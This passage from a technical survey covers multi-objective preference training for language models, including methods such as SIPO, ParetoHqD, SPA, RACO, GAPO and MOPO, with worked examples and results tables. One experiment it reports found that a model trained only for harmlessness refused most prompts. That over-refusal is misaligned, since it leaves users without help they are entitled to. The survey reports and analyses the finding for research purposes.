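Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the comedy team wanted D to win the pooled ranking, it could submit the help desk's order backwards with D moved to the front: D, E, C, B, F, A. D would then have the highest pooled win rate, at 60%, and A would fall to 50%.

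With three scenarios, the pooled preferences can form a cycle. If the help desk, the comedy app and the consumer-advice line contribute equally, A beats C in two scenarios out of three, C beats D in two, and D beats A in two. No list of scores can put A above C, C above D and D above A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three responses alone would give them identical scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes more generally that the model's assumption about the structure of preferences may not hold, and examines when it does.

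Labelling each pair with its scenario removes these contradictions, provided the model also receives the label. When labels are missing, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. Their method detected the unlabelled difference between the two kinds of comparison and showed more uncertainty where the two aims conflicted.

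### Writing a response that beats both originals

Even within one scenario, labels for different qualities often conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted these conflicts in two public datasets. In BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity, at least two labels conflicted in 11.86% of pairs across three qualities and in 17.94% across five.

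To measure the effect, they trained models on samples of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were in conflict. More conflict produced worse fronts with both training methods. At 90%, the method that trains a model for each objective and then merges the models' weights did little better than no preference training.

Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the losses for two conflicting objectives are negatives of each other. Both losses are always positive, so this can't be literally true, but they do push the model in opposite directions. With equal weights, their effects cancel exactly when the model has no preference between the two responses, so training leaves it unchanged at that point.

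Their remedy, SIPO, tries to replace the conflict with a third response that is better than both originals on every objective. They call such a response Pareto-optimal, although it only has to dominate two particular responses and others might still dominate it. The method works as follows:

1. Train one model for each objective with DPO, using the original labels.
2. Write new responses by blending the models' next-word predictions in six different proportions.
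3. Have a model criticise each new response, for example with three suggestions for making it safer and more helpful, and then rewrite the response accordingly.
4. Score the results with the implicit rewards of the DPO models and of several merged versions, and keep only responses that beat both originals on every score. If several pass, take the one with the highest average.
5. Pair the new response with each original, always as the preferred one, and continue DPO training on these pairs. An extra term rewards the model for imitating the new response.

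The researchers obtained 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples and 369 from 582 HelpSteer examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and compared SIPO with three ways of combining DPO objectives and with blending predictions alone. SIPO had the best Pareto front on both datasets, and the paper reports average improvements on BeaverTails of 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness, measured by outside reward models. Selecting responses at random instead of filtering them hurt results more than skipping the criticism and rewriting. Applying SIPO to pairs that weren't in conflict brought no improvement.

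The filter relies on the trained models' own estimates, which can be wrong. The outside reward model rated the new BeaverTails responses on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals labelled as more helpful, so at least some of them can't have beaten both originals. On HelpSteer, the new responses were better on both objectives.

A strict filter can also reject good compromises. To beat both A and B on every quality, a new reply to the phone customer would have to score above 9 for politeness, 9 for robustness and 6 for expressiveness. Suppose a seventh reply scores 8, 8 and 7: "That's a miserable way to lose a screen, and I'm sorry. The warranty covers faults but not falls, so you'd have to pay for this repair, but I can look up the price." It would win at the help desk with 7.9 points, one point ahead of A, and would also come first on the consumer-advice line. SIPO's filter would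 discard it because A is one point more polite and B is one point more robust. A developer who has already chosen a scenario could instead require only that the new response win under that scenario's rule.

### Choosing examples by direction

Developers can also skip pairs and have the model imitate well-chosen examples. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, choose these examples by treating the desired trade-off as a direction in score space. Take the best and worst scores on each objective, **r**^max and **r**^min, and a list of weights **ω**. The method computes a compromise point

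$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{r}^{\min} + \boldsymbol{\omega} \odot (\mathbf{r}^{\max} - \mathbf{r}^{\min}),$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. It then draws a ray from the ideal point **r**^max through **W** and picks the examples nearest to it. A larger weight on an objective keeps the ray closer to the best score on that objective.

On the phone example's scale of 0 to 10, the help desk's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a ray from (10, 10, 10) through (6, 3, 1). The method selects C because it is closest to this ray, at 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for A, 5.6 for B and 5.9 for D. No weighted sum would rank C first. For the comedy app, the method selects D, which is 1.2 points from the app's ray.

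Distance from the ray measures balance but not quality. Response E, for example, is dominated, yet it lies 2.8 points from the help desk's ray, closer than A. Gu and colleagues therefore first restrict the choice to examples on the Pareto front. If the front contains too few, they set it aside, find the front of the remaining examples and add that layer, repeating until they have enough. In the phone example, A, B, C and D form the first layer and E and F the second.

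For each of 11 trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 examples from HH-RLHF. A set this small can cause overfitting, so they added a second stage. They had the first-stage models answer 10,000 prompts, then trained each model on the 50 suitable new answers nearest to its ray.

Gu and colleagues noticed that many models trained by other methods had partly lost the ability to write normally. Some repeated a sentence such as "How are you?" over and over, while others stopped after a few words. The researchers counted a response as collapsed if a short phrase appeared more than three times or if the whole response had fewer than five words:

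| Method | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum | 35.39% | 0.378 | 2,273 |
| Merging the weights of separately trained models | 31.29% | 0.361 | 924 |
| Blending separate models' predictions | 49.71% | 0.355 | 924 |
| DPO on one objective, adjusted for the other | 13.99% | 0.507 | 514 |
| Imitation with the scores written into the prompt | 41.88% | 0.633 | 132 |
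| ParetoHqD | 7.03% | 0.753 | 56 |

The hypervolumes aren't all comparable, because more points can cover more area, and the researchers tested only five trade-offs for the weighted-sum reinforcement learning and the adjusted DPO but 11 for the other methods.

In Gu and colleagues' control experiment, most of the reduction in collapses came from using a few high-scoring examples. Imitating the whole dataset produced collapses in 35.74% of responses, compared with 18.63% for the original Llama 2. The rate fell to 6.74% with a small set selected by weighted sum and 6.11% with a small set selected by direction. Gu and colleagues blame the collapses on weighted sums, which can give the same total to examples with very different balances and so lead the model to learn conflicting patterns, but selecting by direction instead lowered the rate by only 0.63 percentage points.

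Selecting by direction helped more with variety. In a dataset built with a dent in its front, the direction method selected examples from the dent, while the weighted sum selected none. For a developer who wants responses like C, this added variety is the better reason to select by direction.

### Pairs that follow a strict order

In some cases, such as questions about self-harm, harmlessness or honesty must come before helpfulness. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds pairs for these cases using Self-Priority Alignment, a method in which the same model writes the responses, scores them and is trained on the pairs. The model writes three or five responses to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 on helpfulness and on the criterion that takes priority. It then sees all the responses with their scores, writes an improved version and scores that too.

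Because a model's judgments of its own work are unreliable, the researchers filter the prompts in two ways. The first filter keeps a prompt only if the improved response beats every earlier response on both criteria. The second measures how much the scores vary by taking the determinant of their covariance matrix. It drops prompts where the determinant is zero, which the researchers consider uninformative, or too large, which they consider unstable. They had compared Mistral-7B's scores with GPT-4o's on 400 prompts and found that agreement fell sharply once they included prompts with more variable scores. Removing the filters lowered both harmlessness and helpfulness by more than 0.1 points.

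The method labels the remaining pairs in priority order. Write *a* for the score on the more important criterion and *b* for the other. To exclude near-ties, the method also requires that two responses *y* and *y′* satisfy

$$|a(y)-a(y')| + |b(y)-b(y')| \ge \delta,$$

with δ between 2 and 4 points. Finally, it gives each pair a weight in training that grows with the difference between the two responses' total scores,

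$$w = \left(\frac{|a(y)+b(y)-a(y')-b(y')|}{\text{average difference in the batch}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α is at least 1 in the experiments.

This weight works against the priority order. Suppose robustness comes first and politeness second. B beats A by six points on robustness and loses by six on politeness, so the pair is clearly not a near-tie. But both responses total 12, so the weight is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Every pair that contains the improved response is a case of dominance, because the filter requires that response to win on both criteria. The pairs that influence training most therefore tend to be ones that could be ranked without a priority order.

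It still worked quite well. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on pairs from only 300 prompts in SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, and had GPT-4o score its answers to 500 test prompts. Harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. They also built pairs by weighted sum, with four different weights on harmlessness:

| How the pairs were ranked | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
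|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 6 to 4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 7 to 3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted sum, 8 to 2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9 to 1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Strict priority | 9.90 | 7.14 |

The strict order looks better, but the weighted versions apparently had no improved responses to learn from, which may explain much of the difference. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 7 to 8 also made the model less harmless, so the results are probably noisy. Another method, in which a model criticises and improves its own answers, scored higher on helpfulness, at 7.68, but only 9.65 on harmlessness.

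The benefits didn't fully carry over to other data either. On WildGuard, a harder set of safety prompts, the model trained on SafeRLHF became more harmless (from 8.22 to 9.29) but less helpful (from 6.11 to 5.26). A strict order permits this tradeoff, so a developer who uses one should check how much the second quality declines.

The researchers also prove that a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order if the weight on the first criterion is large enough. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weighting robustness more than ten times as heavily as politeness is enough, because even a ten-point lead in politeness can't then outweigh one point of robustness. The two methods therefore differ less in practice than they first appear to.

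### Ranking the same responses several times

All these constructions depend on the judge's scores, and those scores are often inconsistent. For *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) collected responses from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. Devine then had GPT-4 rank each set of seven responses five times, shuffling their order each time. Only 8.4% of the responses that came top did so all five times, compared with 20.2% of those that came bottom.

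Near-ties probably cause much of this inconsistency. Asked for the capital of France, a judge can easily rank "Paris" above "Lyon", but has little basis for choosing between "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". Devine therefore measured the agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For *m* rankings of *n* responses without ties, it is

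$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where R_i is the sum of response *i*'s ranks and R̄ is the average of these sums. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst response to each prompt, using either all the prompts or only those with the highest agreement:

| Training data | Average chat score (out of 10) | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 | 66.4% |
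| All prompts | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9% |

A randomly chosen half of the data gave lower chat scores than the most consistent half in all six languages tested, so using less data doesn't fully explain the benefit. But the improvements are small, and GPT-4 models both ranked the training data and marked the chat test. The reading test needs no judge and shows a much larger difference between all the data and the most consistent quarter. However, the 50% subset did worse on it than the 75% subset, so its results don't improve steadily with consistency.

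High agreement on a whole ranking can also hide an unreliable pair. If a judge ranks the six phone responses twice and swaps only B and C, W is still 0.97. A developer who stores pairs should therefore check the consistency of each pair. Devine suggests that comparing only the top and bottom responses might work better.

Like averaging, repeated ranking doesn't remove a consistent bias. The filter can even select for it, because a judge that always prefers the longer reply will produce rankings that agree perfectly. In Devine's data, GPT-4's own responses had the highest average rank. They may have been the best, but other research has found that GPT-4 overrates its own writing, and asking it five times can't show which explanation is right. Devine suggests combining several judges, which should help as long as they don't share the same bias. Human checks are useful too, although Huang and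 colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4o's comparisons in 76% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, model and criterion.

### Whether to keep the hard cases

A developer who keeps only pairs in which one response wins on every quality arguably discards the cases that teach a trade-off. In the phone example, the developer would keep A over F and C over E. Both pairs would be ranked the same way for the help desk and the comedy app, so training on them could not teach the assistant that the joke in D suits the comedy app.

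Li and colleagues found evidence for this in their experiment. Training data with fewer conflicts produced better Pareto fronts but also narrower ones, so changing the weights changed the model's behaviour less. They suspect the data had become less varied. In an illustrative experiment in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), policies trained only on pairs without conflicts also missed large parts of the Pareto front.

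*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicting pairs as potentially useful. For each pair and each objective, the method estimates how far and in what direction the label would move the model. It then selects the labels that seem most informative, whether or not they conflict with others. With 1,800 labels and two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 with randomly chosen labels. The advantage was much smaller with four or five objectives.

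These scores reflect the whole selection method, so we can't tell from them how much the conflicting pairs contributed. But Vu and colleagues also analysed conflicts separately and concluded that excluding them indiscriminately can discard useful information and make the trained model worse. They add that exclusion becomes less practical as the number of objectives grows, because all the labels agree on fewer pairs.

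The objection is therefore strong against deleting conflicting pairs, but weaker against SIPO, which adds better responses. SIPO also first trains a separate model for each objective on the original labels, including those that conflict. These models already favour different things, and the new pairs then improve all of them. If SIPO had started from the new pairs alone, it would have had little means of adjusting the balance between objectives.

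A developer can do the same with scenarios by adding better responses and keeping the conflicting pairs under their scenario labels. At the help desk, the seventh reply to the phone customer wins all six of its pairs, which gives the assistant a better example than A to learn from. In the comedy app, the same reply scores 7.3 to D's 7.5, a gap too small to rank under the half-point rule, so the assistant still has to learn the preference for jokes from the pairs in which D beats the other original responses.

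## Training a model on the rankings

To train on stored rankings, a developer needs a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's current preferences fit the data. A scenario's rule gives one ranking per prompt, which the loss can use whole or split into pairs. A developer who kept the score vectors can also rank the responses separately for each quality and balance the resulting losses during training, but those losses may push the model in opposite directions.

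### Losses for a whole ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula handles two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to any number by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the full set, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. In each choice, a response's chance of winning is proportional to e^r, where *r* is its reward. If y₁ to yₙ are the responses from best to worst, the probability of the whole order is

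$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The help desk's weights rank A above B and B above C. Suppose that partway through training, the three responses have implicit rewards (DPO's measure of how much each response's probability has changed) of 1, 0.5 and 0. The chance that A is chosen first is 2.718/(2.718 + 1.649 + 1) = 0.506. The chance that B is then chosen over C is 1.649/(1.649 + 1) = 0.622. The probability of the whole order is 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.315, and the loss is −log 0.315 = 1.15. The reverse order would have a probability of 0.070 and a loss of 2.65.

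Splitting the same order into pairs gives three comparisons with probabilities of 0.622 (A over B), 0.622 (B over C) and 0.731 (A over C), and a total loss of 1.26. This treats the comparisons as independent, so they can contradict one another. With these rewards, there is a 21% chance that three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Plackett-Luce gives cycles no probability because it only describes complete orders.

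The two losses also differ in how strongly they push the best and worst responses. The help desk's full order is A, F, B, C, D, E. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, the pairwise loss pushes A's reward up and E's down with a gradient of 2.5 each, because each response appears in five pairs. Plackett-Luce pushes A's reward up with a gradient of only 0.83 and E's down with one of 1.45. A takes part in one choice, while E is passed over in all five, and its predicted chance of being chosen grows from a sixth to a half as responses are removed. So the whole-list loss pushes the worst response, which under these weights is the curt but truthful E, down harder than it pushes the best response up.

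One practical advantage of pairs is that the help desk can leave out the comparison between B and C, whose totals differ by only 0.1, whereas a full ranking has to place one above the other.

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) extended the pairwise loss and arrived at the same product of choice probabilities. They later noticed that it resembled Plackett-Luce. Their method, PRO, uses no reference model. A response's reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives its tokens (words or parts of words). An extra term trains the model to imitate the top-ranked response, which helps keep its writing fluent.

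PRO also reduces the influence of near-ties. In each choice, it multiplies each losing response's reward by the gap between its score and the winner's, and the winner's reward by the largest of these gaps. The scores come from a separate reward model. If the developer used the help desk's totals as scores instead, PRO would multiply both rewards in the final choice between B and C by 0.1, reducing that choice's influence roughly tenfold.

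Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF. They used the original pairs and then longer rankings, with a third response from either Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, or ChatGPT. A different reward model from the one that ranked the training responses scored the results:

| Training data | PRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 55.35 | 52.75 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca response | 58.72 | 59.27 |
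| Pairs plus a ChatGPT response | 67.97 | 64.10 |

PRO did better than DPO on two of the three datasets. But replacing Alpaca's response with ChatGPT's raised both methods' scores by more than the difference between them on any dataset. A developer with limited time should probably spend it finding better responses to rank, as the experiments with MOA and SIPO also suggested.

On the original pairs, PRO beat DPO by 8.5 points on the harmlessness prompts but lost by 1.6 on the basic helpfulness prompts. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it mostly involves adapting style and staying polite, while helpfulness takes more knowledge because it requires specific suggestions. If they are right, a model trained on a ranking that rewards both politeness and correct warranty advice may learn the politeness faster.

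### Keeping the size of the differences

A ranking discards how far apart the responses were. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, presented at a conference in 2025, use a listwise loss that can keep this information. They turn the scores into target shares z₁ to zₙ that add up to 1 and compare them with the model's chances of ranking each response first:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \log \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

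Here *r* is again an implicit reward, measured against the starting model. With two responses and targets of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, this is the DPO loss.

Each target share can be made proportional to e raised to the response's score. The help desk's totals for A, B and C are 6.9, 5.1 and 5.0, so the targets are 76%, 13% and 11%. With implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the model's chances are 51%, 31% and 19%. Training therefore raises A's reward and lowers the other two. It lowers B's by more than C's, although B ranks higher, because B's implicit reward is 0.5 above C's while their scores differ by only 0.1.

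The listwise loss is smallest when the differences between rewards match the differences between totals, which are 1.8 points between A and B and 0.1 between B and C. If the data contains only one order, the Plackett-Luce loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen. The listwise loss is better suited to scores whose differences a developer trusts. If the judges' scores are only good enough to put responses in order, this loss trains the model to match differences that aren't meaningful.

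The loss also depends only on which response comes first. If two responses have tiny targets, it hardly depends on which of them is worse. That may not matter for a help desk that wants good replies, but it could matter if the lowest-ranked responses include both a dull one and a misleading one.

### Whether trained models follow the ranking

These losses are supposed to make higher-ranked responses more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

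Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four open models with about 7 billion parameters each scored 40% to 42%, which is worse than chance. This is partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Averaging over tokens, as PRO does, raised the scores to 53% or 54%. But a model doesn't choose its words according to that average, so the adjusted score is less informative about what users would see.

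The researchers also worked out how well perfect training would do. If a share α of raters prefer response y_w to y_l, the ideal policy π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. Suppose two responses are similar except that the preferred one has 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference model. That model is about a million times less likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one. If 75% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The rejected response is still about 18 times as likely as the preferred one.

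But such cases don't explain most of the failures. For the four models on AlpacaFarm, the median ideal accuracy across a range of β values was between 93% and 99%, more than 50 points above their actual accuracy. With averaging over tokens, the gaps were smaller but still ranged from 19 to 44 points.

DPO's loss can fall without changing which of two responses the model makes more likely. Suppose a consumer-advice line's data prefers B to A, but the reference model makes A 1,000 times as likely as B. If training doubles B's probability and halves A's, the implicit reward now favours B, yet A is still 250 times as likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's order. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone didn't raise ranking accuracy much either, because imitation doesn't teach the model which responses are worse.

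Preference training can still be useful. Ranking accuracy is measured on stored responses, which a model may never write word for word, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose and fell with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's new responses to another model's. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, they moved in opposite directions. A help desk should therefore score new replies sampled from the trained assistant rather than rely on a low loss or on the order of A and B.

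### When the qualities pull in different directions

So far, the scenario's rule has settled the trade-off before training. If a developer instead gives each quality its own preference pairs, each quality has its own DPO loss, and the trade-off has to be made during training. Developers usually do this by minimizing a weighted sum of the losses.

These weights aren't equivalent to weights on scores, because a DPO loss uses only which response won. It would treat B's six-point lead over A on robustness like a one-point lead, so the same weights could lead to a different balance.

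Conflicts also become visible in the gradients. The gradient of a loss shows how to change the model's parameters to increase that loss fastest, so training steps in the opposite direction. Imagine a model with only two parameters. Politeness would improve fastest along the direction (4, 1) and robustness along (−3, 1). With equal weights, the combined step is

$$\tfrac12(4,1) + \tfrac12(-3,1) = (0.5,\,1).$$

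The change in a quality from a small step is the sum of the products of matching entries in the step and that quality's gradient. Politeness improves by 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3, but robustness gets worse, changing by −3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = −0.5. A step of (0, 1) would have improved both by 1. The weighted sum did not produce this step because politeness had the larger gradient.

A step that improves both qualities doesn't always exist. On a single conflicting pair, such as A and B, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any method that searches for such steps therefore depends on other prompts and pairs where the qualities are compatible.

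### RACO's conflict-averse steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for better steps with a method called RACO. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, which other researchers developed in 2021 for training one network on several tasks. RACO needs preference pairs for each quality but no reward model. Each training step works as follows:

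1. Compute each quality's DPO loss and gradient on a small batch of pairs.
2. Combine the gradients with the developer's weights, as in the ordinary weighted sum.
3. Look for the step, within a set distance of the combined one, that does the most for whichever quality gains least. This step equals the combined one plus a correction, which is itself a mixture of the qualities' gradients. A constant *c* between 0 and 1 sets the length of the correction relative to the combined step.
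4. If a quality's share of the correction is larger than the developer's weight for it, cut it down to that weight. This is called clipping.
5. Rescale the clipped correction to its intended length, add it to the combined step and update the model.

Take the two-parameter model again, with equal weights and *c* = 0.5. The best correction consists of one part politeness to six parts robustness, so their shares are 0.143 and 0.857. Clipping cuts the robustness share to 0.5. The results are:

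| Step | Direction | Change in politeness | Change in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.50, 1.00) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| With the correction | (0.00, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| With the clipped correction | (0.04, 1.32) | 1.48 | 1.20 |

The correction turns the loss of robustness into a gain but gives up some politeness. Clipping moves the step slightly back towards politeness. Chen, Li and colleagues added clipping because the original method tended to overcorrect in favour of the quality with the smaller weight.

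Neither feature guarantees protection. If the developer gives politeness a weight of 0.8 and robustness 0.2, the weighted sum changes robustness by −6.8. The correction consists entirely of the robustness gradient, but it is too small to offset the whole loss, so robustness still changes by −2.4. Clipping reduces the robustness share from 1 to 0.2, but the mixture contains nothing else, so rescaling restores the original correction.

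The convergence theorem shows that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point where training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning that its gradient is zero there. The point is also Pareto-critical, so no small change improves every quality at once, to a first approximation. But the theorem allows *c* = 0, which turns RACO into ordinary training on the weighted sum, so ordinary training has the same guarantee, with a tighter bound on how long it takes. A second theorem shows that with two objectives, clipping can speed up progress on the weighted loss, but only compared with the unclipped correction. Neither theorem shows that RACO improves on ordinary training, so the case for using it depends on the experiments.

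One of these used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labelers judged which summary had the higher quality, and the shorter summary automatically won on conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and compared RACO with the weighted sum and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods made Llama better at preferring the higher-quality summary, but only RACO also made it better at preferring the shorter one.

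For each criterion, the measure converts the model's preference for the response that criterion ranks higher into a number between 0 and 1, then averages the results. When the criteria disagree about a pair, the pair's two numbers always add up to 1, so the sum of the two averages can rise only through pairs on which the criteria agree. RACO apparently learned those pairs better, which is useful, but it can't have satisfied both criteria where they disagree.

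RACO again had the best Pareto front when newly written summaries were scored for quality and faithfulness to the original post. Its advantage was largest when one of these two objectives was weighted much more heavily than the other.

On BeaverTails, Chen, Li and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-5.1 compare the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%, depending on the model, the weights and the competing method. Some of the poor results came when harmlessness had a weight of 0.8. The researchers explain that at high harmlessness weights RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A developer who put 80% of the weight on harmlessness may not have wanted that trade, though it may be a good one in general.

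RACO's constant *c* also needs tuning. The researchers chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for models without instruction tuning. When they compared nearby values on the summaries, a larger *c* improved quality slightly but made them longer.

### Equal progress in GAPO

An older approach, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, doesn't use weights. It finds the shortest vector that some mixture of the gradients can produce. If that vector isn't zero, stepping along it improves every objective. For the two-parameter model, the vector is (0, 1), which improves politeness and robustness equally.

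*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that equal progress isn't always desirable. If an assistant is already polite but gives in easily, robustness should improve faster than politeness. The shortest vector also depends most on the smallest gradient, which often belongs to the objective that needs the least work. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length (or by the square of its length) before looking for the shortest vector. Objectives with larger gradients then improve faster, but whether they are the ones that need the most work depends on the model. In the two-parameter example, politeness has the larger gradient and would gain about 30% more than robustness.

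They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with reinforcement learning on a dataset of safety-related questions, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

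Training on one objective alone made performance on the other much worse. The model trained only for harmlessness refused to answer most prompts. GAPO scored better than multiple-gradient descent on both objectives, although the reward models that produced the scores also guided the training. GPT-4o's judgments on separate prompts also favoured GAPO over the other methods that balanced both objectives.

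A variant called P-GAPO lets a developer weight the objectives. It scales all the gradients to the same length, multiplies each by its objective's weight and adds them. This prevents an objective from dominating just because its gradient is large, but it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the two-parameter model would again lose robustness.

P-GAPO mostly did better than ordinary weighted rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. RACO's experiments on summaries found the reverse pattern. The studies used different data, models and kinds of training, so their results can't show which method handles lopsided weights better. GAPO saves memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer. Li and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to other models.

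### Floors inside training

A developer who thinks in floors can build them into training instead of weights. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* presents a method, MOPO, that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. It learns from preference pairs alone. Write p(y) for the chance that response *y* beats a comparison model's response on the main quality, and q_k(y) for the same chance on another quality *k*. The problem is

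$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[p(y)] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[q_k(y)] \ge b_k \text{ for each } k.$$

The constant τ limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and b_k is the floor. As in SITAlign, the solution gives each floor a multiplier that grows when the policy falls below it. MOPO uses these multipliers to weight each training response, then trains the policy to imitate the responses in proportion to their weights.

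Estimates from a limited set of pairs can make a policy appear to meet a floor when it doesn't. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of each q_k. It looks for the reweighting that makes the policy look worst on that quality while staying close to the original data, and requires the policy to meet the floor even under that reweighting.

This would suit a help desk that wants the politest replies subject to a minimum level of robustness, though the minimum holds only on average, as with SITAlign. A bigger problem is that the practical version doesn't keep the minimum the developer set. Because a good minimum is hard to know in advance, MOPO regularly resets it to a fraction of the level an earlier policy reached. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy's robustness starts at 0.5, the minimum is 0.45. If robustness falls to that level, the next minimum is about 0.41, and after five resets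 like this it is below 0.30. MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy, so the penalty for moving away from the reference doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point either.

The moving floors help MOPO explore different trade-offs, but a supplier that has promised a fixed minimum would have to switch them off. With a fixed floor, training does not improve a quality much beyond the floor unless the main objective also benefits, so a developer who wants more robustness has to set the floor higher. For example, the GAPO experiments tested Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 5.02 but harmlessness only from 1.78 to 1.83. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the method soon put little weight on harmlessness.

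### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

MOPO's tests included one of the few experiments with three qualities that resemble politeness, robustness and expressiveness. The researchers trained phi-1.5, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF and used public reward models to score its replies for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. The scores below are normalised averages over 2,000 prompts:

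| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Imitation with the scores written into the prompt | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| DPO on pairs without conflicts | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Each model trained on a single quality did badly on the other two. MOPO reached positive scores on all three, about half the maximum for helpfulness and somewhat less for humour and harmlessness. It dominated DPO trained on pairs without conflicts, which supports keeping the conflicting pairs. It didn't dominate the imitation method, which was slightly more harmless.

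In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the same three goals, the closest match found in a larger model. They argue that a method can get stuck if it never lets an objective worsen, because a model might need to become a little less helpful for a while before it finds a style that is both funnier and more helpful. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), therefore tolerates temporary losses.

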